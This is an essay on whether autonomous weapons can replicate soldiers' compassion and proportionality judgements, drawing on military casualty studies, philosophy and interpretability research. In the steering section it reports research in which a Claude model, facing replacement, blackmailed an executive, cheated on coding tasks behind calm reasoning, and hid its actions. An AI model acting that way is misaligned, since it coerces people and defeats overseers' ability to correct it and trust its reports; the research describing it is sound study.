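The best-known evidence is a survey by the Mental Health Advisory Team (2006), which the US Army Surgeon General's office set up to study troops in Iraq. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Report highlights effects of repeat deployments on US soldiers*, 1,320 soldiers and 447 marines answered the survey in August and September 2006, and the survey was the first in its series to cover battlefield ethics.

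In the results Arkin lists, about 10 per cent of the troops said they had mistreated noncombatants. Only 47 per cent of soldiers and 38 per cent of marines agreed that noncombatants should receive dignity and respect, and 17 per cent thought troops should treat all noncombatants as insurgents. Well over a third would allow torture to save a comrade or get important information. Troops with high levels of anger were nearly twice as likely as those with low levels to report mistreating people.

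These answers weaken the claim that soldiers are a dependable source of compassion, but they do not show that anger kills more people than compassion saves. "Mistreatment" in the survey meant unnecessarily hitting or kicking a noncombatant or damaging property, so the 10 per cent is not a count of killings. Troops were reporting their own conduct, and some probably left out the worst of it. Those in heavy combat also had more reasons to be angry and more chances to hurt someone, and a single survey cannot separate the two. None of the findings Arkin lists concerns mercy, so they provide no evidence for the compassion side of Heller's comparison.

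Arkin also cites a 1975 study of Vietnam that deals more directly with killing. It found that all the men in heavy combat, a third of those in moderate combat and 8 per cent of those in light combat had seen atrocities, or had committed or abetted the murder of noncombatants. These figures count witnesses as well as perpetrators, so a massacre by five soldiers in front of fifty others would add fifty-five men to the total.

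### Mistaken identity

Heller's claim that compassion cannot prevent accidents relies on two estimates. He writes that 70 per cent of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq resulted from misidentification, citing the law professor Gregory McNeal. But the data in *Guest Post*, McNeal's summary of research on US air strikes, cover only strikes that US Central Command planned in advance and put through a formal procedure for estimating civilian harm. Fewer than 1 per cent of these strikes harmed civilians. Of those that did, 70 per cent involved a failure to identify the target, 22 per cent a weapon malfunction, and 8 per cent a conscious decision that the military advantage outweighed the harm.

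So out of 10,000 such strikes, fewer than 100 would harm civilians, and mistaken identity would explain fewer than 70. The percentage refers to incidents rather than deaths. It also excludes air support for troops in an emergency and everything that happened on the ground. Leaving out ground incidents is a large omission because *Reducing and Mitigating Civilian Casualties* (2013), a Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis report for the US Joint Staff, identifies shootings at checkpoints and around convoys as the main cause of civilian casualties during the counterinsurgency in Iraq.

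The other estimate, 50 per cent, comes from a report by Larry Lewis for CNA (2018), an American research organisation that analyses military operations. In it, Lewis attributes about half of the civilian casualties US forces caused in Afghanistan to misidentification. "Casualties" includes the wounded, and the report cites no dataset for the figure. According to the Joint Staff report, which Lewis also wrote, reliable counts for Afghanistan began only in 2009, the eighth year of the war.

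Evidence from a later air campaign looks very different. *"Mistakes" in War* (2024), which the journalist Azmat Khan co-wrote, draws on more than 1,300 US military assessments of alleged civilian harm in Iraq and Syria between 2014 and 2018. The military attributed only 4 per cent of the cases it accepted as credible to misidentification. At the sites The New York Times visited, misidentification was a major factor in 17 per cent of incidents, and those incidents accounted for nearly a third of the civilian deaths and injuries. Military investigators often worked from incomplete information, so the 4 per cent figure is probably too low.

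Mistaken identity is clearly a common cause of civilian deaths in modern war, but the estimate that it accounts for 50 to 70 per cent of them is not reliable enough to quote. Heller's argument that pity cannot help a civilian whom a soldier sincerely mistakes for a gunman does not depend on a figure that high.

Whether someone shoots the wrong person depends partly on how sure they want to be before firing. CNA describes an incident in Kunar, Afghanistan, in 2011. American soldiers who had been attacked every day for a week saw four people digging on a ridge, one with what looked like a weapon. They fired, killing one girl and wounding four others. The victims were between 6 and 17 years old and had been cutting grass with sickles. Fear of another attack made waiting seem dangerous, which supports Arkin's case for a robot that can take the risk of waiting. But concern for the people on the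 ridge could also have led someone to look again before firing.

In Uruzgan the year before, American helicopter crews attacked a convoy that they believed was hostile. They stopped firing when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested women, running from the vehicles. The attack caused 23 civilian casualties. A machine could also learn to recognise such clothing, but somebody would first have to think of training it to do so.

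### How many soldiers fire

To show that mercy towards enemy soldiers is rare, Heller writes that nearly 90 per cent of soldiers will kill in combat when the law allows it. His footnote supports a weaker claim, because its figure, from the Vietnam War, is for soldiers who *shoot at* the enemy, and many soldiers who shoot never hit anyone. He takes the figure from a chapter in a book on robot ethics.

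Arkin repeats a figure that supports the opposite conclusion. The American military writer S. L. A. Marshall claimed in 1947 that only 15 per cent of the men interviewed had fired at enemy positions during an engagement in the Second World War, although 80 per cent had had the chance. Arkin does not mention that historians have long disputed whether Marshall ever collected the data behind this ratio.

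Even if figures of this kind were accurate, researchers could learn little from them about mercy, because neither measures how often soldiers had an enemy in their sights, could have shot safely, and chose not to. A frightened man who keeps his head down has not spared anyone, and a soldier who fires in nineteen encounters but lets a man go in the twentieth is still counted as a soldier who fires.

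### Mercy that is rare

Even if Heller is right that soldiers seldom spare a lawful target, being spared mattered a great deal to the man who walked away at Anzio. Heller dismisses the "mere possibility" of such cases as a reason to reject autonomous weapons, and he has a fair answer, which is that the lives of people killed by angry soldiers mattered just as much to them. If machines prevented many of those deaths, the rarity of mercy would count in the machines' favour. But that answer depends on numbers that nobody has, and it assumes that enemy soldiers' lives can be traded for civilians' lives.

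His warning about mercy's dangers does not help him much here. Mercy will hardly ever decide a war if soldiers rarely show it, and if they show it often enough to lose one, his claim that it is rare must be wrong. Heller accepts the first point, since he says mercy is harmless to an army only while it stays exceptional. There is still a real risk that a spared soldier will kill later. Trevelyan took that risk on behalf of his own men, but the German might equally have deserted or spent the rest of the war in a prison camp.

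Remote warfare may also leave more room for mercy than Heller allows, since he treats it as too distant for the freedom not to fire. *In Defense of (Virtuous) Autonomous Systems*, which favours autonomous weapons, says that drone operators, unlike artillery officers, often watch a target for many minutes or even hours and get to know the person's wife and children. McNeal reports that drone pilots in Afghanistan could not decide on their own to fire but could decide not to. Air Force leaders told them that they would not face discipline for returning with all their bombs, even if they had gone against a ground commander's orders.

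### One fault in every copy

A soldier's bad judgement mostly stays with that soldier, but every sentry weapon running the same software shares its faults. If the software tends to mistake a sickle for a rifle, nobody might notice for most of the year, and the weapons might have a better record than any soldier. During the harvest, when farmers carry sickles, every copy in the province would make the same mistake in the same week. An average error rate measured in winter tests would not have revealed this risk.

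Heller's side can reasonably answer that a correction also reaches every copy. Armies are poor at passing lessons on. US forces in Iraq changed their tactics in 2005 after many shootings at checkpoints and around convoys, but Joint and Coalition Operational Analysis found that the lessons did not appear to reach Afghanistan. A software update could have reached weapons there in a day.

However, someone has to discover a fault before anyone can correct it. It took eight years to get reliable casualty figures in Afghanistan, and the Times reporters found misidentification at air strike sites far more often than the military recorded it. Those failures were human, and replacing the soldiers at the checkpoint with machines would not fix them. If an army does not investigate whom its weapons kill, the same fault will remain in every weapon, so Heller can answer this objection only for armies that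 count the dead honestly.

### Real soldiers and future machines

Heller accuses his opponents of comparing machines with an imaginary soldier who sees clearly, thinks rationally and controls his temper. Renic and Schwarz, in *Crimes of Dispassion*, accept that this soldier is an ideal, but reply that Heller's machine is one too. Heller says it is "only a matter of time" before autonomous weapons comply with the law better than people. Renic and Schwarz point out that such weapons need training as well as programming, that frequent updates make them harder to verify, and that people may die in the course of improving them. They think it highly unlikely that these weapons will work consistently as intended in the messy conditions of a war zone.

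Existing machines also make mistakes. In Iraq in 2003, an American Patriot air-defence system misclassified a US Navy jet as a ballistic missile. The operator had not been monitoring the available information and did not check it before switching the launchers to a mode that allowed the system to fire. The system fired seconds later, killing the pilot. CNA uses the case to illustrate human error, but the machine's misclassification also contributed to the death.

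CNA also warns that obeying rules is not enough to prevent harm. An early study of self-driving cars found that they were five times as likely to crash as ordinary cars, although they were never at fault. They kept to the rules of the road but did not anticipate other people's bad driving. Those cars are old now, but Lucas's standard has the same problem, because a weapon could obey the law in every attack and still kill people whom a more cautious one would have spared. CNA therefore recommends comparing how often autonomous and ordinary weapons hit the wrong people, instead of checking only whether they follow the rules.

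Soldiers can improve as well. In May 2009, an incident at Bala Balouk in Afghanistan killed at least 26 civilians, by American estimates. The new commander, General Stanley McChrystal, then made protecting civilians a priority. Planners placed snipers in advance to reduce the need for artillery or bombs, and studied daily life in an area so that troops would not mistake it for a threat. International forces caused fewer civilian casualties over time, with no apparent harm to their missions or their own safety. The US Army had also put more battlefield ethics into its training after the 2006 survey, according to its *Defense Department Releases Mental Health Assessment Findings*. A future weapon should have to perform better than well-led, well-trained troops, not just better than the angriest troops in Iraq in 2006.

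Heller can answer part of this objection by making his claim conditional. He wants people to certify a weapon before its release instead of controlling each attack, so he can say that armies should use only weapons that have outperformed soldiers in realistic tests. That position is reasonable, but it gives up the confident forecast and gives nobody a reason to trust a weapon that has not yet passed. Heller's evidence will most likely come first from narrow tasks such as finding tanks, where compassion already mattered little.

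### Killing without anger

Heller's comparison also assumes that the worst things soldiers do come from passion. Renic and Schwarz object that some of the largest atrocities were committed without passion. They criticise killing dominated by classification, calculation and efficiency, though not every system in war, since the law of war is itself a system. In the Second Boer War, for example, British forces swept the country in drives organised like a sporting shoot and measured success by a weekly "bag" of people killed, captured and wounded.

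Robert McNamara, the US defence secretary and a former car executive, relied on numbers to manage the Vietnam War, above all the body count. Troops had to kill as many suspected enemies as possible, and the definition of a suspect widened until it could include anyone wearing a conical hat or the loose clothes that Americans called "black pajamas".

Renic and Schwarz use three processes described by the psychologist Herbert Kelman to explain how such systems weaken restraint. Authorisation lets people hand their moral judgement to a superior. Routinisation breaks killing into small tasks, which leaves fewer moments when anyone would stop to ask whether it is right. Dehumanisation removes the victims from the group to whom moral rules apply. Autonomous weapons could strengthen all three. An operator with seconds to respond tends to defer to a computer that seems neutral and clever. Programmers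 and commanders each handle only part of the work. The target is a pattern in data that the system has matched to a category.

Renic and Schwarz say they do not consider autonomous weapons morally equivalent to genocide. Their evidence is historical analogy, and no record yet shows that autonomous weapons have changed an army in the same way. The nearest modern case is the American drone programme, where they argue that targeting standards fell as killing became routine. Barack Obama later said that "the machinery of it started becoming too easy".

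Heller could fairly reply that people filled every position in these systems. Soldiers capable of compassion carried out the drives in South Africa and the killings in Vietnam, and people chose the targets for the drones. Their compassion did not stop any of it. He could add that a weapon with a fixed definition of a lawful target would not widen that definition under pressure to raise the body count.

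That reply shows that keeping people involved is not enough, but it does not support his claim about emotions. Removing anger and fear would prevent some crimes, but not those that happen when an organisation efficiently applies a bad definition of the enemy. A weapon would apply its definition consistently, but officials under pressure for results could widen it. Some soldiers in Vietnam could at least see that the person in black clothing was a farmer. A lawyer reviewing the weapon would probably catch a category as crude as black clothing, but might miss a bad one that software had inferred from thousands of people's movements.

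## Whether compassionate conduct is enough without feeling

Heller asks only that a weapon behave well. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser published two arguments against this standard. The first is that moral judgement cannot be fully written as rules, so a machine that runs on rules will sometimes judge wrongly. The second is that a machine cannot act for the right reasons, even when it does the right thing.

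### Judgement without a rulebook

Moral philosophers have long doubted that rules can cover every case. John McDowell wrote in 1979 that however subtle a moral code was, applying it mechanically would seem wrong in some cases. Orwell's reluctance to shoot a man who was holding up his trousers is an example. A programmer could add a rule for that case, but the next one would involve something else. Even John Stuart Mill, whose utilitarianism rests on a single principle, thought that hardly any kind of action was always obligatory or always wrong.

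So it is plausible, though unproven, that moral judgement goes beyond any list of principles, but it is less plausible that a machine needs such a list. Purves and colleagues had in mind a computer following instructions that its designers wrote, which fairly describes Arkin's governor. Training a language model instead adjusts billions of numbers until the model's output resembles human writing, and nobody writes moral principles into those numbers. A computer still runs the model step by step, but the steps are additions and multiplications, whereas McDowell was writing about principles concerning things like harm and promises. Physical laws presumably govern brain cells too, but that does not mean anyone's conscience can be reduced to a moral code.

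Bellaby (2021), in *Can AI Weapons Make Ethical Decisions?*, argues that even a weapon that learns is bound by its programming, and that its makers set the framework for its decisions. To be truly autonomous, it would have to reflect on its instructions and be able to reject them, which would make it too unpredictable to use. This is a good argument for holding people responsible for what the weapon does. It is weaker support for the claim that the weapon only follows rules, because upbringing and training shape a soldier's judgement too, and nobody concludes from this that the soldier only follows rules.

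A learned system can avoid the objection to rules and still judge badly. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?* (2026), researchers added an emotion to moral situations and asked seven models to rate how acceptable each was, from 1 to 7. Positive emotions such as pride tended to raise the rating and negative ones such as fear to lower it, although remorse raised it and relief lowered it. In one set of cases about justice, the added emotion reversed the models' ranking of reasonable and unreasonable claims up to 20 per cent of the time. Human raters showed no such systematic shift. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* argues that military robots are certain to make mistakes, and should therefore be able to interpret people's blame and respond to it. That would let soldiers correct a bad judgement without writing a rule, but only after the robot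 had made it.

Purves and colleagues concede that a machine with no moral judgement might still do less harm than a soldier. A soldier can get the facts wrong, make a bad moral judgement, or carry out a sound decision badly, for instance by firing too late. Suppose a tired soldier makes 20 mistakes in 100 encounters, 17 of them about facts or timing, while a machine makes eight, all of them moral. The machine then wrongs fewer people even though it makes more moral mistakes, so the case against it depends mostly on the argument about acting for the right reasons.

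### The soldier who hates

Simpson (2024) explains in *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons* that this argument applies even to weapons whose moral decisions are as good as people's. Purves and colleagues support it with an imaginary soldier who hates people of a certain ethnicity and joins a just war for the chance to kill them. He obeys every rule and kills only lawful targets. Most people would still be uneasy about sending him, or about sending a sociopath who kills only the right people but doesn't care about the moral reasons for sparing the rest. Purves and colleagues think an autonomous weapon is in the same position.

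This argument may condemn too many killings. The racist soldier has broken no law, and plenty of ordinary soldiers fight for pay or because they were conscripted. If killing is wrong whenever the killer's reasons are poor, much lawful soldiering is wrong. Purves and colleagues accept that the racist soldier acts wrongly. They add that knowing a few sociopaths will get through recruitment is different from deploying them in large numbers as a matter of policy, and they liken using an army of machines to the latter.

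Young (2022), in *Should Autonomous Weapons Need a Reason to Kill?*, replies that soldiers do not necessarily act ideally, and defends deploying autonomous weapons on that basis. Young also considers whether a weapon's behaviour might express its commanders' reasons for deploying it, and denies that this would justify preferring human troops, even ideal ones.

Another, simpler explanation for the unease about the racist soldier is that nobody believes he will keep obeying the rules. His hatred is a reason to expect a massacre when his officers are not watching. A machine has no hatred, so that fear does not apply to it. The sociopath is a closer match for the machine, because only the rules restrain him and they do not cover every situation.

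The argument also has an odd consequence for landmines, which Purves and colleagues accept. A mine that could recognise and spare civilians would face a moral objection that an ordinary mine does not, because it would choose whom to kill and do so without reasons. Yet a child who crossed such a mine unharmed would seem to have no grounds for complaint. Purves and colleagues reply that the lives the mine saved could outweigh the objection. They say the same about autonomous weapons in general, so the argument does not support an absolute ban. Simpson thinks the argument is unsound.

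Its other premise is that a machine cannot act for reasons at all. On the standard account, a reason combines a belief with a favourable attitude, usually a desire. *Artificial Moral Agents* (Misselhorn, 2022) traces this account to David Hume. For example, a woman's reason for going to the library is that she wants to read *Anna Karenina* and believes the library has a copy. Purves and colleagues deny that a machine has beliefs or desires. The philosopher Daniel Dennett, by contrast, attributes beliefs and desires to anything whose behaviour is easiest to predict by doing so, such as a chess program that "wants" to win. By this standard, a weapon that went out of its way to spare the wounded would have a reason for doing so.

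Dennett's standard is lenient because it depends on what helps the observer, regardless of what happens inside the machine. A stricter test would be to find an internal state that represents the other person's plight, alter it, and check whether the machine's conduct changes. Researchers can now do something like this with language models.

### Being moved

On a functional account, compassion is any state that detects suffering and reliably moves its owner to relieve it. In *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, the psychologists Goldenberg and Gross (2026) take this kind of view of emotions in general. They do not think a machine would need conscious feeling to have emotions. They give the example of a group facing a common threat. Because the group's attention narrows and its decisions speed up, they count its fear as a real emotion, even though it is spread over many people.

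Critics reply that this account leaves out the middle part of compassion, which is being moved. If the machine has no subjective experience, it cannot be moved. Haiden imagines a weapon that does everything it can to preserve life, even at great risk of its own destruction. It could deliberate at length about the value of a life but could not feel the weight of taking one, and nobody would have to live with the decision afterwards. Wenger, Cameron and Inzlicht (2026), in *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher*, add that because AI has no emotional experience, it has no genuine motivation to relieve suffering. That does not clearly follow, because Haiden's weapon risks destruction to save a stranger, which looks very much like motivation, and the two sides disagree about whether such motivation is genuine.

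Feeling can draw people's attention to something that matters, as when Trevelyan recognised that the man on the heath shared his pleasure in the sunrise. It can also keep them from shooting when the rules would allow it. Many people also think it gives a kind act its moral worth. Jenkins and Purves (2016), in *A Dilemma for Moral Deliberation in AI*, find it plausible that robots will lack capacities, such as empathy, that are indispensable to human moral decisions. A machine might still achieve some of the same effects in another way.

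### Noticing that someone is in danger

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) reports a search for emotion-like states in Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. The researchers had the model write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotions and recorded its internal activity as it processed them. For each emotion, they averaged the activity and subtracted the average across all the emotions. The result is a "vector", a list of numbers that represents a direction in the model's activity.

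In one test, a user wrote that they felt great after taking Tylenol, their pain was gone and they wanted more. When the researchers raised the dose in the message from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, which is life-threatening, the "terrified" vector became more active, although the user reported no distress. The German at Anzio was also enjoying himself while in mortal danger, and a system that represents danger this way might have detected the danger he was in. The "loving" vector also rose just before Claude replied to users who were frightened, bored or annoyed with it, so the pattern does not simply copy the user's mood.

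A machine can therefore probably notice what matters without feeling anything, since noticing only requires representing the right facts. But the user had told Claude the dose, whereas a weapon would have to infer from a camera image that a man was unarmed and unaware of the weapon.

### Restraint when the rules run out

Researchers can test whether a vector affects conduct by adding it to the model's activity as the model runs, which they call steering:

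*h*′ = *h* + *α* × *d*

Here *h* is the activity at some point in the network, *d* is the direction for the emotion, and *α* sets how far to push the activity in that direction. A negative *α* pushes it the opposite way.

In one scenario, an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that learned that another system was about to replace it and that the executive in charge was having an affair. It blackmailed the executive 22 per cent of the time. Goldenberg and Gross report that steering the model towards "desperate" and away from "calm" raised the rate to 72 per cent, and that the opposite steering lowered it to zero. According to Anthropic's own summary of the research (2026), the released model rarely behaves this way.

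Moderate "anger" increased blackmail, but strong "anger" led the model to tell the whole company about the affair, which destroyed its leverage. Reducing "nervous" also made blackmail more likely. In programming tasks that the model could not complete honestly, extra "desperate" activity increased cheating. Sometimes the model's written reasoning stayed calm and methodical in these cases, so an inspector reading only that reasoning would have seen no sign of the state behind it.

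These results show that an emotion-like state can restrain a model, but that state was calm, not compassion. The calmer model may have left the executive alone without any concern for him.

Cadile (2025), in *Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action*, studied something closer to compassion, the willingness to leave a task to help someone. In one scenario, a model collecting coins comes across a person being harassed. When steered away from empathy, the small model Qwen2.5-7B noted the harassment but kept collecting coins. When steered towards empathy, it wrote that it could not ignore someone in distress and would step in. Steering worked about 65 per cent of the time with this model and 62 per cent with another, Phi-3. A third model, without safety training, responded to 94 per cent of attempts to add empathy, but produced repetitive or empty text when Cadile tried to remove it.

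Cadile's measure may not capture empathy, though. All of Phi-3's answers scored below zero on it, and the kinder ones scored closer to zero. Cadile suggests that the direction may represent an "absence of task focus". A sentry that stopped focusing on guarding would also hold fire, but not out of mercy. In addition, the models only described what they would do, and helping required no sacrifice from them.

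Other studies suggest that no single control sets a model's compassion. *Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) reports that steering a model with directions that reveal empathy has at most a partial effect on its empathy scores. *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial* (2026) finds that empathy lies along several directions. *Do LLMs "Feel"?* (2025) traces circuits for six basic emotions and uses them to control the emotion in a model's text, but compassion is not one of the six.

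Researchers can also change a model's moral choices without using an emotion. *Echoes of Deeds* (2026) extracted a direction that represents a history of moral conduct. Adding it made models choose the moral option more often, and subtracting it made them more self-serving. On a separate set of moral stories, adding and subtracting it both had strong effects in five or six of the eight models, depending on the measure.

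In *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?*, Peiris (2026) suggests that emotion vectors may not represent emotions. People use emotional language to describe situations, so a pattern for "desperate" will overlap with one for an agent that is running out of options. Peiris points to Anthropic's results for a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, in which positive emotion vectors made destructive actions more likely and negative ones made them less likely. A "perfectionist" vector, which describes a personality, had the same restraining effect as one for paranoia.

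If the situation drives the behaviour, steering a weapon's model towards calm might change its tone but not its actions. In a crisis with few options left, it could still escalate because such crises often escalate in its training text. Peiris proposes testing this by checking the emotion vectors during episodes in which Mythos Preview hid what it was doing. Anthropic's report describes these episodes but doesn't give the vector readings. If the vectors stayed flat, a monitor for desperation would miss the concealment.

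Goldenberg and Gross have a different doubt, because fear in a person reorganises attention, speeds up decisions and lasts for a while, and they see no such reorganisation in Claude. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors mostly follow whatever passage the model is reading or writing, although the model can look back at earlier ones. Concern that fades with the next paragraph would be of little use on a long mission. Mythos 5 has already attacked people it would have called off limits if asked.

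In principle, a machine could restrain itself without feeling anything, because it only needs a state strong and lasting enough to outweigh its task. None of these experiments tested whether concern for a person would stop a model from hurting them during a long task whose rules allowed the harm.

### Compassion as readers rate it

*Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (Ovsyannikova, Oldemburgo de Mello and Inzlicht, 2025) reports four psychology experiments, with 556 participants in total, on how compassionate AI seems to people. Participants read short accounts of good and bad experiences, each with one reply by a person and one by ChatGPT, and rated the replies for compassion on a five-point scale.

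In the third experiment, the human replies came from volunteers trained to answer a crisis helpline. ChatGPT's replies scored 0.83 points higher than the volunteers' among the 126 participants who did not know who had written each reply, and 0.38 points higher among the 121 who did. In a smaller experiment with 58 people, every reply was labelled with its author, and ChatGPT still scored 3.91 against the responders' 3.41.

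The comparison is somewhat unfair to the responders. There were only five of them, and they were trained for telephone calls, where they can listen and ask questions. The raters were also judging replies to other people's troubles rather than their own.

Wenger and colleagues asked participants to imagine themselves in situations such as arriving to find that their father had died in his sleep, and then to choose a reply from a person or from an AI, knowing which was which. In the first three studies, with 152, 196 and 195 participants, they chose the human 57 to 62 per cent of the time. Yet they rated the AI's replies higher, and in the first two studies they also thought more effort had gone into them. The AI's lead was more than 0.8 points on a seven-point scale when student research assistants wrote the human replies, but fell to about 0.2 when helpline responders and other people chosen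 for their empathy wrote them, so part of the AI's advantage in the earlier studies came from comparison with weaker human replies.

*AI-Generated Empathy*, a review in a psychology journal, finds that people prefer human empathy even when they have to wait for it. They seem to want something from a person beyond the wording, possibly the knowledge that somebody cared, although the ratings cannot show that this was the reason.

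### Moral worth

People who want to know that somebody cared may think that caring makes a kind act good. Immanuel Kant thought instead that a man who helps others out of duty, when he has no sympathy left, acts with moral worth, whereas a merchant who is honest because it suits his business does not. Misselhorn places machines that can recognise and respond to moral considerations between the two. They have no will and no temptations to resist, but unlike the merchant, they do not do right merely because it happens to be profitable. If Kant was right, even a person's act can have moral worth without feeling, and the worth of a machine's act depends on whether the machine can have reasons. But if moral worth comes from being moved by feeling, the acts of a machine without experience cannot have it.

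Neither ratings nor steering can show whether a machine feels compassion. Raters judge the machine's words, which an unfeeling system could also have produced. Steering shows that an internal state affects conduct, but it could do so whether or not the machine felt it. Claude learned from human writing, so it would probably have an internal pattern for tenderness even if it had only predicted how tender people behave. Sofroniew and colleagues say that their findings do not imply subjective experience, though the findings do not rule it out either.

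The German at Anzio needed only to be spared, and a machine without feelings could have spared him. The moral worth of the act matters more to people deciding whether to admire whoever spared him than to him. Purves and colleagues noted that there might be nobody to praise if an autonomous weapon behaved admirably, but they did not think this was a serious problem.

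## Whether proportionality can be reduced to a calculation

Proportionality in attack seems to be the humane requirement best suited to a machine, because a machine can calculate without feeling anything. Anyone who applies the rule has to forecast the harm to civilians, estimate the military advantage, and then judge whether the harm would be excessive. Armies already use software for the forecast, but the final judgement is much harder to reduce to a calculation.

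### Forecasts and casualty thresholds

Before a planned air strike, military staff estimate how many civilians it is likely to kill. *Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) describes their tools, which include blast radius calculations, casualty estimation models and tables that quantify the probability of civilian harm.

The US military has combined such estimates with casualty thresholds. Drinkall (2025), in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, describes the system from Gregory McNeal's synthesis of leaked documents and testimony. Planners gave each strike a "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilians they expected it to kill, and strikes above a set limit needed approval from the Secretary of Defense or the president. The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In Afghanistan in 2008, an urban strike with a value of 35 reportedly needed outside approval,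 possibly from as high up as the Secretary of Defense.

A threshold like this determines who decides on an attack, not whether the attack is lawful. A strike that would kill 29 civilians to destroy one truck is below the Iraq limit but plainly excessive, while one that would kill 31 might be lawful if the target mattered enough. Dorsey worries that people forget this difference and reduce proportionality to "mere numerical computations". Decision-support systems could make this more likely because they produce numbers quickly and for far more targets. Dorsey accepts, though, that they can also help protect civilians.

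Even forecasting civilian harm involves deciding what to count, and it may also involve deciding how much weight to give each death. Chatham House (2018), a British foreign policy institute, counts disease and damage to the natural environment as civilian harm, and sees no reason in principle to exclude mental harm, though it is hard to measure. Provost (2024), in *Collateral kids*, asks whether the law requires commanders to give more weight to the deaths of children than to those of adults. If the law does, the expected deaths of ten children at a school would count as more harm than those of ten adults at a depot, and someone would have to decide how much more before a computer could calculate the total.

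Military advantage is even harder to estimate. Destroying a bridge may delay an enemy column for a week, or for only an hour if the enemy has boats nearby. The people making the estimate also usually want the attack to go ahead. The Israeli legal scholar Mordechai Kremnitzer warns of a tendency to exaggerate the advantage, and would count only what planners realistically expect rather than hope for. His comments appear in *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime is Proportionate*, a report by Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel (2019).

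### The missing weight

Suppose that planners have solved all these problems and agree on two possible strikes. Strike A has a military advantage of 6 and an expected harm of 4. Strike B has an advantage of 3 and a harm of 1. The simplest way to combine the numbers is

score = advantage − *w* × harm

where *w* is the weight of one unit of harm. A then scores 6 − 4*w* and B scores 3 − *w*. If a score above zero means that the strike may go ahead, the result depends entirely on *w*:

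| *w* | Score of A | Score of B | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | 2.5 | Both allowed, A preferred |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.8 | Both allowed, B preferred |
| 2 | −2 | 1 | Only B allowed |
| 4 | −10 | −1 | Neither allowed |

A scores higher than B only if *w* is below 1. A scores above zero only if *w* is below 1.5, and B only if *w* is below 3. Two officers could agree on every fact about both strikes and still reach opposite decisions because they used different values of *w*, which the law does not specify. Arkin's governor avoided this problem only because its designers filled in each cell of the table by hand.

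Planners also cannot choose *w* once and reuse it, because its meaning depends on how they score the advantage. If they doubled every score, so that A had an advantage of 12 and B of 6, all three limits on *w* would double too. A weapon with *w* set to 2 would not carry out strike A under the old scores but would under the new ones, even though the danger to people living near the target was the same.

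The law may not call for this kind of sum. At a *w* of 1.6, strike A scores −0.4, but it might still be lawful. The treaty forbids "excessive" harm, and on one reading harm that only slightly outweighs the advantage is not excessive. A programmer who accepted that reading would need a second number to set how much imbalance to tolerate. The treaty also tests each attack separately, and requires a commander to choose the less dangerous of two targets only when they offer a similar advantage. So at a *w* of 1.2, software that picked the higher score would choose B, but a commander could lawfully choose A.

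Chatham House calls "excessive" a "wide but not indeterminate standard". That seems right, since some attacks are clearly excessive and others clearly are not. Reasonable people could decide many of the cases in between either way, and a formula replaces that range of judgment with a single cutoff.

### No common scale

Some critics think that *w*, the coefficient that would convert military value into permitted deaths, is missing because no such number exists. In their view, civilian deaths and military advantage have no common unit, so one can't be subtracted from the other any more than kilograms can be subtracted from hours. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, who helped to run the main experiment on the subject, comes close to this view in the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals*, where he says that "nobody can actually say what this number should be".

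The usual reply is that commanders already trade the two against each other. An officer who approves strike A and refuses strike B is inconsistent under this formula, because approving A implies a *w* below 1.5 and refusing B implies a *w* above 3. A machine would at least make its value of *w* visible, whereas an officer may apply one without noticing.

This is a good argument for writing the rate down, but it does not show that the rate is right, or that an officer has a stable one. If he approves a strike on Monday and refuses a similar one on Friday after seeing photographs of the dead, a *w* calculated from his decisions would be an average of judgments that changed with his mood. People can also make some comparisons without a common unit, but only in extreme cases. For example, flattening an occupied apartment block to kill one sentry would clearly be excessive.

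Kremnitzer proposes expressing the military advantage in lives too. Suppose a rocket launcher would probably kill 20 people if it stayed in use, and destroying it would kill five civilians. The comparison is then between 20 lives and five. But someone still has to predict what the launcher would have done, and decide whether the lives of one's own soldiers count the same as those of foreign civilians. If one group counts double, the calculation again includes a weight like *w*.

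He also suggests that planners imagine the attack in reverse and ask how many of their own civilians' deaths they would accept as justified if the enemy had a similar target to hit. This relies on sympathy more than arithmetic, because it makes planners think of the victims as people like their own families. A person would have to answer the question before a machine could use the answer.

### How far experts agree

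If trained people reached similar judgements, a machine could learn from them, as the triage systems do, and would not need a formula. In *Unreliable protection*, Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and colleagues (2020) tested whether such people agree by questioning 289 academics from 11 countries who specialise in the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public.

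Each participant read about an attack on the enemy's main headquarters and another on a relatively small air base, and was told that the same advantage could not be gained with less harm. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate could choose to allow the attack only if it killed no civilians, to allow it for almost any number of civilian deaths, to name a maximum number of deaths, or to say that they could not give a reasoned answer.

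The academics and officers clearly understood the principle. They chose the two extreme answers less often than the public did. They also allowed more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, while the public's answers were nearly the same for both.

But their numbers were far apart. The Israel Democracy Institute's *Proportionality in Public Policy* reports that the median academic would accept up to 125 civilian deaths in the attack on the headquarters. The middle half of the academics differed by as many as 450 deaths, and even the middle fifth differed by as many as 100. The officers were stricter, with a median of 50, but the middle half of them differed by up to 183 deaths.

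Neither academic discipline nor combat experience explained the differences. Nationality explained some of them, because Americans in both groups allowed more deaths and agreed with one another less. Some academics also changed their answers for irrelevant reasons, such as the order of the two targets or whether the question mentioned a figure of 30 deaths. The officers showed no significant bias of this kind, which is mildly reassuring for armies that give their officers casualty limits.

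These figures come only from people who named a maximum. The descriptions were also short, and Kremnitzer attributes part of the disagreement to different ideas of what destroying the headquarters would achieve. Better military intelligence might reduce that part, but it would not change the other causes he identifies, which are the vagueness of the rule and conflicting moral intuitions.

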